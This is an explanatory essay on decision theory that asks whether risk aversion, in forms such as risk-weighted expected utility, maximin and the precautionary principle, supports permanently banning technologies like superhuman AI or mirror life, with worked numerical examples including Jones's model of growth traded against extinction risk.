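# Does risk aversion favor the permanent relinquishment of dangerous technologies?

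## The choice between building and banning, and what risk aversion means

Relinquishing a technology, or banning it, means deciding never to develop or use it. People consider this for technologies that could bring very large benefits but might instead cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. A ban gives up the benefits to avoid the catastrophe. Risk aversion is, roughly, a willingness to accept a lower average result in exchange for more safety, so it seems obvious that a risk-averse person or society should favor a ban.

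Whether risk aversion favors a ban depends on what the worst outcome is and on what exactly "risk aversion" means. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, uses a theory of risk aversion to argue that people should accept very costly limits on their activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies the same theory but finds that a moderately risk-averse donor who judges futures by the total happiness in them should pay for a peaceful end to humanity, because survival carries a small chance of a very long future of misery. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this result or to reject the values that led to it.

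People have proposed giving up whole technologies since at least 2000. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as threats to human survival. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the relinquishment Joy wanted could not stop developments that were coming anyway, and he preferred ethical guidelines and oversight. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI. Outside AI, 38 scientists urged in December 2024 that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence of its safety emerges. Mirror life refers to hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Nobody has created such an organism yet, and Kalra, Nicotra,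 Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that it could be possible in 10 to 30 years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations to prevent it.

Even a person who is indifferent to risk can support a ban on mirror life, because it would mean giving up so little. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. Mirror bacteria might serve as factories for useful mirror-image molecules, but chemists could probably make enough of those without them. The choice is harder for technologies with an enormous upside, where the average result favors building and only risk aversion could lead someone to support a ban.

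### A numerical example

Suppose that humanity can either build a dangerous technology or ban it. Building it has three possible outcomes: a long, flourishing future of very great value; extinction; or a long, miserable future that is worse than extinction, for instance because a small group oppresses everyone else for as long as humanity lasts. Banning it leads to a future without the technology, which is better than extinction but far less valuable than what the technology might have made possible.

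| Outcome | Value | Chance if humanity builds | Chance if humanity bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing future | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Future under the ban | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Miserable future | −1,000 | 0.2 | 0 |

The numbers illustrate how different rules for choosing handle the same facts, and are not estimates for any real technology. Only the distances between the values matter. A flourishing future is a thousand times as far above extinction as the future under the ban is. The table also treats the future under the ban as certain, which no real ban could guarantee.

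The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, or in a moral choice how good it is. To find an option's expected utility, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For building, that is

0.7 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1,000) = 700 + 0 − 200 = 500.

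The ban's expected utility is 1 × 1 = 1, far below the 500 for building, so someone who maximizes expected utility builds. But the 500 is an average. Humanity would get only one outcome, worth 1,000, 0, or −1,000.

Much of the margin comes from the low value assigned to the future under the ban. If that future were worth 600 instead of 1, the ban would have the higher expected utility. One can therefore argue for relinquishment without appealing to risk aversion, by claiming that life without the technology would be very good.

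We can compare rules by their break-even chance, the probability of catastrophe at which building and banning are equally good under a given rule. In a simpler version of the example, extinction is the only danger and has probability *c*. Building then has an expected utility of 1,000 × (1 − *c*), which equals the ban's utility of 1 when *c* is 0.999. At a 99% chance of extinction, building would still be worth 10, ten times as much as the ban. Many people will find that reckless, which probably explains a good part of the belief that risk aversion must support a ban.

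In the full example, a catastrophe can be either extinction or a miserable future, and misery is twice as likely as extinction. If that ratio stays fixed and *c* is the chance of a catastrophe of either kind, the expected utility of building is 1,000 × (1 − *c*) − 1,000 × ⅔*c*. This equals 1 when *c* is just under 0.6, well above the 0.3 in the table. The possibility of an outcome worse than extinction lowers the break-even chance from 99.9% to about 60%, even without risk aversion.

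### Two things called risk aversion

When economists call someone risk averse, they often mean that the person has a curved utility function, meaning that each further gain in wealth adds less value than the one before. Suppose that the value of a sum of money to someone is its square root, so $100 is worth 10 to her and $49 is worth 7. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, so she would rather have $49 for certain, or even $26. She is still following the standard rule of maximizing expected utility, and she is cautious about money only because the second $50 would add less utility than the first.

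Some caution does not fit that explanation. Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. She is choosing between two reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species. At the other she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks each equally likely. If each new species is worth one unit of utility, the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the safe trip 49, so the standard rule requires her to gamble.

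Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to take the 49 birds. If so, the reason cannot be a curve, because the hundredth bird would please her exactly as much as the first. She must be giving the bad outcome, a birthday with no new birds, more weight than its probability of one half. This is a different kind of risk aversion from the square-root kind. It concerns how much an outcome counts in the decision, and leaves alone the question of how good the outcome would be. (Philosophers also write about a reluctance to make things worse by one's own act, and about a dislike of unknown probabilities; neither is at work in Sheila's case.)

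The values in the table are utilities, so they already reflect any diminishing returns to wealth or length of life. A person who believes that a tenfold increase in either is much less than ten times as good should write down a smaller number than 1,000 for the flourishing future. Writing down 1,000 and then discounting it because extra wealth matters less would count the same consideration twice. But a person who gives extra weight to worse outcomes can keep the 1,000 and still hesitate to build.

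### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), is the best-developed account of this second kind of caution. It belongs to a family of "rank-dependent" theories that economists began to develop in the 1980s. In these theories, an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and its rank among the option's possible outcomes.

The calculation, as Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets it out, starts from the worst outcome and climbs. List the option's outcomes from worst to best, with values *u*₁, *u*₂, and so on up to *u*ₙ. Then

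REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*P*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁),

where *P*₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as *u*₂, *P*₃ the probability of doing at least as well as *u*₃, and so on. In words: take the worst value, which the chooser is sure to get at the very least, and add each step up in value, multiplied by *r* of the chance of getting at least that far.

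The risk function *r* turns probabilities into weights. It never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A convenient family of functions is *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ. The chooser is risk averse when *k* is above 1, more so as *k* increases, and inclined toward risk when *k* is below 1.

Buchak illustrates the theory with a job at a start-up company. The table gives the utilities and probabilities from that example, and the weight each outcome receives when *r*(*p*) = *p*².

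| How the start-up does | Utility | Probability | Chance of doing at least this well | Weight in REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.3600 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.5500 |
| Great success | 6 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.0899 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The expected utility of the job is 4.01. Its REU is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1. Failure has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 0.36, and the best outcome has a weight of only 0.0001. All four outcomes still count, unlike under maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst possible outcome, although REU with a very large *k* comes close to that rule. A good enough outcome can make up for a bad one, but it has to be much better than expected utility would require.

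The safe trip gives Sheila 49 birds whatever happens, so its REU is 49. The gamble gives her at least 0 birds and a 0.5 chance of 100 more, so its REU is 100 × *r*(0.5). She should take the safe trip whenever *r*(0.5) is below 0.49. If *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ, this is true for any *k* above about 1.03. At *k* = 1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate, the gamble is worth about as much to her as 35 birds for certain, and at *k* = 2 it is worth 25.

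Buchak thinks reasonable people can differ in how cautious they are. Choosing under uncertainty involves two aims, in Buchak's view. Prudence is making sure that things do not go too badly, and venturesomeness is keeping open the chance that they go very well. Buchak thinks no argument shows that one must count for more. Suppose someone is choosing between law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10, where failure in either is worth 0. Expected utility ranks music slightly higher, at 1 against 0.99. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², law ranks higher, at 0.9801 against 0.1, and would do so even if success in music were worth 90. Buchak considers both choices reasonable.

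Reasonable attitudes to risk have limits. Choosing law school over music school would be overly cautious with a 98% chance of success in music, and choosing music school would be foolhardy with a 0.1% chance. Buchak places the cautious limit near the point where a person cares five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which Mogensen translates into an *r*(0.5) of one sixth. A birdwatcher at that limit would give up the gamble for a guaranteed 17 birds.

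### The Allais choices

Sheila's case persuades only those who already share the intuition that she may play safe. A defender of expected utility can reply that she is making a small mistake. The better-known evidence comes from a set of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered lottery tickets at random. There are four gambles, in two pairs.

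| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Offered A or B, people tend to choose B, the certain million. Offered C or D, they tend to choose C. Each choice seems sensible by itself, but no one can make both while maximizing the expected utility of the money. Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so they add the same amount to both sides and drop out of the comparison. What is left is the same choice twice: a million on all of the last eleven tickets, or five million on ten of them and nothing on the other. Preferring B to A requires that

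0.11 × *u*($1 million) > 0.10 × *u*($5 million) + 0.01 × *u*($0),

and preferring C to D requires the reverse. No curve in the value of money can help, since the contradiction holds whatever the three utilities are.

Giving extra weight to worse outcomes removes this problem. Let $0 be worth 0, $1 million worth 1 and $5 million worth 2, with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Then B has an REU of 1 and A has 0.9901, while C has 0.02 and D has 0.0121, which matches what people choose. This happens because *r* is steeper at high probabilities. Reducing the chance of getting at least a million from 100% to 99% lowers the weight on that million by 0.0199, nearly ten times the 0.0021 drop when the chance falls from 11% to 10%.

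People make predictable errors, so the fact that they choose this way does not make it rational. The philosophical case for the Allais preferences is that they reflect something a sensible person could care about. Gamble B is the only one of the four that guarantees anything. In the second pair, the chooser will probably win nothing whichever gamble she picks, so she has little safety to protect. On Buchak's view, utilities and probabilities alone do not settle how a person should trade a high chance of something good against a low chance of something better, and the standard rule does not allow people to decide that for themselves.

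As Mogensen notes, defenders of expected utility can also accept the preferences by describing the outcomes more fully, a suggestion that goes back to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Drawing ticket 100 after choosing A means getting nothing and also regretting a lost million, which is worse than getting nothing after choosing C. With regret included, the two ways of getting nothing are different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. This reply is fair for people who would feel that regret. But if outcomes can be redescribed freely, the standard rule becomes nearly empty, because almost any pattern of choices will maximize the expected utility of something. The reply also does little to accommodate Sheila's preference if she would feel no regret and simply wants to be sure of some birds.

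Whether a person weights outcomes by *r* or by bare probability makes little difference to many everyday choices. Buchak compares a coin flip for ten dollars with a certain four dollars. Two people with different attitudes to risk might disagree about a single flip, but over a long series they will nearly always agree, because the flips are almost sure to average close to five dollars each. Attitudes to risk matter most when the choice comes only once and the worse outcomes are far worse than the rest. Both conditions hold for the choice between building and banning. In the example, building starts from −1,000, has a 0.8 chance of reaching at least 0, and a 0.7 chance of reaching 1,000, so its REU is

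−1,000 + 1,000 × *r*(0.8) + 1,000 × *r*(0.7).

The ban is worth 1 under any risk function, so building is better exactly when *r*(0.8) + *r*(0.7) is more than 1.001. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the sum is 1.5.

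## The case for a ban: worst outcomes deserve extra weight

The case for a ban rests on the feature of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) that explained the Allais choices. A risk-averse chooser gives more weight to a small shift in probability when it makes a terrible outcome less likely than when it makes a superb outcome more likely. Buchak illustrates this with three ways a donor might do good. Existential insurance lowers the chance of a terrible outcome, as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons might. An existential lottery ticket raises the chance of a superb outcome, as a program to settle Mars might. A steady program, such as handing out mosquito nets, makes the ordinary future slightly better.

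Suppose the terrible outcome is worth −100, the ordinary one 0 and the superb one 100. Insurance moves 0.01 of probability from terrible to ordinary, and the lottery ticket moves 0.01 from ordinary to superb. The steady program adds slightly more than 1 to the value of the ordinary outcome. All three raise expected utility by exactly 1, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent among them. Buchak doesn't specify the starting probabilities. If the terrible and superb outcomes each start at 5%, and *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gains are as follows.

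| Option | What changes | Gain in expected utility | Gain in REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Chance of avoiding −100 rises from 0.95 to 0.96 | 1 | 1.91 |
| Steady program | Ordinary outcome rises from 0 to 1.11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket | Chance of 100 rises from 0.05 to 0.06 | 1 | 0.11 |

The gain from insurance is 100 × (0.96² − 0.95²), and the gain from the ticket is 100 × (0.06² − 0.05²). Other starting probabilities would change the figures but not which gain is larger, as long as *r* keeps getting steeper as the probability rises.

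This donor is cautious about how the world turns out, and so does not prefer the nets. They are almost sure to help somebody, but they do nothing about the worst outcome. Buchak adds that the ranking assumes equal expected utilities, and that nuclear war is far worse than a present that already contains a great deal of poverty and disease.

### When a ban is insurance

A ban resembles insurance because it removes the chance of catastrophe, but it also gives up a very valuable chance of a flourishing future. In the running example, the ban has an expected utility of 1 and building has an expected utility of 500, so risk aversion alone must outweigh the entire difference to favor the ban.

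Whether it can do so depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the future under the ban, compared with how much better the flourishing future is. Buchak's climate example shows what happens when the potential loss is much larger than the potential gain. A government chooses between an industrious policy, which puts no limits on carbon emissions, and a precautionary policy, which limits them heavily. The industrious policy carries a 5% chance of six degrees of warming, and the precautionary policy carries a 1% chance. If the warming does not happen, everyone is better off under the industrious policy.

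| | Present people | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrious policy | −1,000 (5%) or 500 (95%) | −10,000 (5%) or 500 (95%) |
| Precautionary policy | −1,000 (1%) or 0 (99%) | −10,000 (1%) or 0 (99%) |

For future people, the industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and the precautionary policy has −100, so a risk-neutral future person would choose the industrious policy. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the values become about −764 for the industrious policy and −248 for the precautionary one, so a future person with this function would choose precaution. This function gives 12% of the weight to the worst 5% of outcomes and 82% to the worst half, which is close to the most cautious attitude Buchak considers reasonable. Much less caution would be enough, because the order reverses when the exponent *k* is about 1.18.

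Present people with the same risk function would still choose industry, which they would value at about 320, against −25 for the alternative. They would need a *k* of nearly 10 to change their minds. For them, the loss from drastic warming would be only twice the gain from unrestricted industry, while for future people it would be twenty times the gain. Buchak sides with future people, who are at least as numerous and have more to lose, and whom Buchak thinks we must presume to be very cautious.

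The stakes favor precaution much more when the danger is a miserable future than they do in the running example, where the only danger is extinction. A miserable future is about as far below the future under the ban as a flourishing future is above it, so the possible loss is roughly as large as the possible gain. In the running example, the possible loss is 1 and the possible gain is 999.

### Building and banning under risk-weighted expected utility

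The next table shows how the REU of building in the running example falls as *k* rises, and how the weights on the three outcomes change.

| *k* | Weight on misery (probability 0.2) | Weight on extinction (probability 0.1) | Weight on flourishing (probability 0.7) | REU of building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 500 | Build |
| 1.5 | 0.284 | 0.130 | 0.586 | 301 | Build |
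| 2 | 0.360 | 0.150 | 0.490 | 130 | Build |
| 2.5 | 0.428 | 0.162 | 0.410 | −17.6 | Ban |

At *k* = 2.5, misery carries slightly more weight than flourishing, although it is less than a third as likely. Since the two are equally far from zero, the REU of building is negative, and the ban, worth 1, is better.

The ban becomes the better choice when *k* exceeds about 2.43. Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution corresponds to a *k* of about 2.58, so with these numbers only people near the cautious end of the reasonable range would choose the ban. Buchak thinks most people are much less cautious than that. Risk aversion still makes a large difference in this example. If misery remains twice as likely as extinction, the break-even chance of catastrophe falls from about 60% for a risk-neutral chooser to about 35% at *k* = 2 and 29% at *k* = 2.5.

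This argument holds even when the stakes are astronomical, provided that the best and worst futures grow in proportion. If a flourishing future is worth a billion and a miserable one minus a billion, the weights stay the same and a chooser with *k* = 2.5 still prefers the ban, by a much wider margin. A future large enough to hold that much happiness could presumably hold as much misery, so the argument still applies when people make the common appeal to the size of the future that building could make possible.

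The case for the ban fails if the miserable future is impossible. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is still 0.3, but every catastrophe is extinction. At *k* = 2.5, building is then worth 1,000 × *r*(0.7), or about 410, while the ban is still worth 1.

### When extinction is the worst that can happen

We can work out how much risk aversion helps a ban when extinction is the only danger. Let extinction be worth 0, the future under the ban 1, and a successful technology *G*. If building succeeds with probability *p*, its REU is *G* × *p*ᵏ. This is greater than 1 exactly when

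*p* > *G*^(−1/*k*),

so the break-even chance of extinction is 1 − *G*^(−1/*k*).

| Value of success, as a multiple of the future under the ban | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 68.4% | 60.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 100 million | 99.999999% | 99.99% | 99.94% |

When success is worth ten times the future under the ban, risk aversion lowers the break-even chance of extinction by up to thirty percentage points. When it is worth a thousand times as much, someone near Buchak's limit would still build at a 93% chance of extinction. Risk aversion raises the chance of success they require from 0.1% to 6.3%, which is still very low. When success is worth 100 million times as much, risk aversion barely changes the break-even chance.

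If success is worth a thousand times the future under the ban, a person would have to have a *k* of at least 66 to ban the technology because of a 10% chance of extinction. A birdwatcher with a *k* of 66 would rather see one new species for certain than have a 50% chance of seeing ten billion billion of them. Nobody is that risk averse, and on Buchak's view nobody could reasonably be.

Many people will find this result absurd, since extinction seems far worse than life without some technology. In the example extinction is worse, but the difference is small compared with what a flourishing future would add. On this scale, extinction is bad mostly because it rules out that future, and a permanent ban rules it out too. A person who rejects the conclusion probably rejects the scale, either because of diminishing returns or because the deaths themselves seem to matter more than the scale allows.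 Both are disagreements about the value of the outcomes, and raising *k* is a poor way to express them.

Risk aversion can favor a ban when the technology's benefits are moderate. Suppose that the future under the ban is worth 600, a flourishing future is still worth 1,000, and building carries a 30% chance of extinction. A risk-neutral chooser would build, because building has an expected value of 700. A risk-averse chooser with *k* = 2 would value building at only 490 and prefer the ban. Ordinary risk aversion can therefore support banning a technology that would improve an already good future by two thirds, without any appeal to miserable futures.

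### Maximin and the precautionary principle

People who follow maximin would ban the technology in all of these cases, because they compare only the worst possible outcomes. The worst outcome of building is worth −1,000, or 0 if extinction is the only danger, while the ban is worth 1. They would therefore choose the ban however valuable a flourishing future is and however unlikely the catastrophe is.

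Few philosophers defend maximin as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two options, one worth 7 or 6 depending on circumstances and the other worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

Policymakers know this reasoning through the precautionary principle, which has no single agreed wording. Under the weak version in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further. They held that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that an activity's proponents should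 bear the burden of proof. Applied strictly, the Wingspread version comes close to banning a dangerous new technology until its developers can show that it is safe.

Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, quotes the complaint that everyone applauds the principle and nobody is quite sure what it means. Gardiner's solution is to use maximin, but only in special circumstances. Three of his conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls, and the last is a further safeguard. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, they are:

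- The chooser cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or can know them only very insecurely.
- The chooser cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner makes the rule intuitive with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second seems much wiser, because an extra $50 matters so little compared with being shot.

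Mirror life seems to fit these conditions well. Scientists cannot put a reliable probability on disaster, the disaster could be unacceptable, and humanity would give up little by never creating the organisms. A technology with enormous benefits fails the condition about gains, because people care a great deal about what they would give up. Gardiner thinks climate change meets this condition because the costs of stabilizing emissions are large but manageable. Sunstein (2024) disagrees in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, arguing that a serious attempt to eliminate the worst climate outcomes would make energy much more expensive and would probably increase poverty and unemployment.

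Sunstein, a legal scholar, also doubts that the rule achieves much where it does apply. If people can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe while giving up almost nothing, they obviously should, and they hardly need a special principle to see that. Dropping the condition about gains would make the rule matter in more cases, but it would also bring back the cases in which maximin looks unreasonable.

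Another way to extend the rule is to hold that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading of the condition about gains to Aldred. If extinction is such an outcome, the values 0 and 1,000 do not belong on one scale, and no benefit, however large, can justify a risk of extinction. Someone who accepts this can support a ban on any technology that credibly threatens human survival.

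But the same reasoning justifies unlimited spending against every such threat. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) compares each threat to a black hole that draws in all the time and money available for anything else. There are many possible threats like this, and spending everything on one leaves nothing for the others. Munthe sees a resemblance to Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of eternal torment outweighs every worldly consideration. He concludes that a theory of precaution has to set some limit on what people give up for it, including the benefits they forgo as well as the time and money they spend.

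One of Munthe's proposals for setting the limit is that, if one option is good enough, people should be willing to give up much more to avoid options with more drastic risks. A comfortable, secure future without the technology might count as good enough. Defenders of a ban could then turn down a much better future without claiming that safety is worth any sacrifice. They would have to explain why being "good enough" matters so much and why they set the threshold where they do.

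### How much can missing probabilities justify?

Economists raised a different objection to Rawls, that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk averse. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when people can't assign any probabilities, because they can then focus on the worst case without giving extreme weight to an outcome they know is unlikely. But he thinks such complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that the chance of disaster is between, say, 1% and 5%, and the more they know about the odds, the stronger the economists' objection becomes.

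In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, on three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason, because the burdens of precaution come now and the benefits much later. And the probabilities may be unknown. The first two grounds don't require risk aversion, since a risk-neutral person should also want to correct these mistakes. They support stronger precautions than governments now take, but they give no reason to ban a technology if the risk-neutral calculation favors building it, as it does in the running example.

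Sunstein's later statements put more emphasis on costs. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. The rule becomes attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are so bad that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor eliminating them, or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, Sunstein is wary of giving up technologies that might produce "miracles", his term for extraordinarily high payoffs with a low or unknown probability, which he sees as a possible mirror image of the worst cases.

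By 2024 Sunstein had reduced the matter to how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one loses by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin selects a ban, which Sunstein would reject if a loss of that size is not a big deal. He uses artificial intelligence as a harder case, in which eliminating the worst outcomes would also mean losing very large gains in wealth, health and safety. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable where genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that people may end up taking too many. This position falls well short of recommending that people permanently give up a very valuable technology.

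*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), also by Buchak, argues that risk aversion supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does, because risk aversion identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. This seems right about the choice between building and banning. People who want to ban a technology that might cause lasting misery are mainly worried about the misery, and learning that its probability is exactly 20% would do little to reassure them.

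### Counting the costs of precaution

Critics of the precautionary principle often object that precautions carry their own risks. In one of Sunstein's examples, a ban on genetically modified crops might prevent ecological harm but deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food. A ban on a powerful technology might leave humanity without protection against other dangers. If the principle forbids anything that could cause serious harm, it may forbid the precaution too.

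Buchak replies that REU already counts these losses. The value of an outcome includes every harm and benefit, whatever its source. Good outcomes still count, so there is a limit to what a risk-averse person will give up for safety. In the climate example, unrestricted industry is worth 500 if the warming does not happen. Even a future person with *k* = 2.5 would prefer it if that value were above about 1,090, while a risk-neutral person would prefer it at anything above about 420.

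Maximin handles the same example badly. The worst outcome for future people is −10,000 under both policies, so the rule gives them no reason to prefer a 1% chance of it to a 5% chance. Bans raise the same problem, because humanity could surely still die out after giving up the technology. Since extinction is possible with or without a ban, maximin can favor the ban only if building might lead to something worse than extinction, or if the chooser disregards the risk that remains under a ban as too small. Under REU, lowering the chance of a terrible outcome always has some value.

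The minimax regret rule also takes forgone benefits into account. For each way the world might be, a chooser works out how far each option falls short of the best one, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the running example, a ban falls short by 999 if the technology would have succeeded, and building falls short by 1,001 if it leads to misery, so the rule narrowly favors the ban. If extinction is the only danger, building can fall short by at most 1, and the rule favors building. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin as a precautionary principle because it gives weight to forgone benefits. Buchak objects that it ignores every shortfall except the largest, much as maximin ignores every outcome except the worst.

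Buchak answers the critics of precaution by letting good outcomes count, but this makes the case for a ban depend on how good the best outcome is. In the running example, where a miserable future is worth −1,000, building is the better choice at *k* = 2.5 if a flourishing future is worth more than about 1,045. The threshold is about 737 at *k* = 2 and 287 for a risk-neutral chooser. A very cautious person therefore has reason to ban the technology if the best future is about as good as the worst is bad, but loses that reason if the best future is even 5% further from extinction in value than the worst.

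## How much extra wealth or life is worth the risk

The running example gives the flourishing future a value of 1,000, which may be far too high for someone with curved utility. A lower value can support a ban even if bad outcomes get no extra weight.

If extinction is the only danger and success is worth *G* times as much as the future under the ban, the break-even chance of extinction under expected utility is

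1 − 1/*G*.

That is 50% if *G* is 2, and only 9% if *G* is 1.1. Two models of advanced AI imply very different values of *G*. People should accept little risk according to the model in which the benefit is mainly wealth, but could accept a great deal according to the one in which it is longer life.

### Faster growth against a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Each year that society uses the AI, the economy grows at rate *g* and humanity faces a chance *δ* of extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to use it. Yearly consumption per person grows from *c*₀ to *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that the survivors consume *c* every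 year from then on.

Death is worth 0, so a planner who maximizes expected utility picks the *T* that makes e^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. Using the AI slightly longer reduces the chance of survival at the rate *δ*. It also raises utility, at the rate *g* × *u*′(*c*) × *c* / *u*(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when

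*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and the standard estimate of the value of a year of that person's life is about $250,000, so Jones sets *v* at 6 for the United States today. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. Eventually life becomes too valuable to risk for more growth. Population size doesn't affect the condition, because it scales the loss and the gain equally.

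How soon people should stop depends on the shape of the utility function. The model uses a form that is standard in economics:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1.

The coefficient of risk aversion *γ* (gamma) measures the curvature. The higher it is, the faster additional consumption loses its value. The constant *ū* determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, and Jones chooses it to make *v* equal 6 at today's consumption.

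Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the historical US rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction per year. People should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, *v* is 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, so consumption is about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about two thirds. With *γ* = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

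The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is less than the value of life today, so the best choice is never to use the AI, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. The right choice also depends on how rich people already are. With *γ* = 2, a year of life at half of today's average US consumption is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so poorer people have more reason to take the risk.

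### Why unlimited wealth cannot justify much risk

When *γ* is above 1, the term *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1−*γ*) is negative and approaches zero as consumption grows, so utility rises toward *ū* but never passes it. With *γ* = 2, the function is *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. A year of life today has a utility of 6. That would rise to 6.5 with twice the consumption, 6.9 with ten times as much, and at most 7 with any amount.

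So *G* cannot exceed 7/6, and the break-even chance of extinction cannot exceed 1/7, or about 14%. With *γ* = 3 the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is 1/13, or about 8%. If the flourishing future in the running example consisted only of greater wealth, it would be worth at most about 1.17 on this scale instead of 1,000. Someone with *γ* = 2 would then refuse a 30% chance of extinction without giving bad outcomes any extra weight. (Adding that extra weight, with REU and *k* = 2, would lower the limit from 14% to about 7%.)

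These limits assume that people stay at today's level of consumption if they refuse the AI. Jones also builds a model in which consumption would grow by 2% a year without the AI. A planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and adoption carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Ordinary growth would gradually bring people close to the same ceiling, which makes refusal more attractive. The table below gives the highest chance of extinction the planner should accept. In the last two columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

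| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
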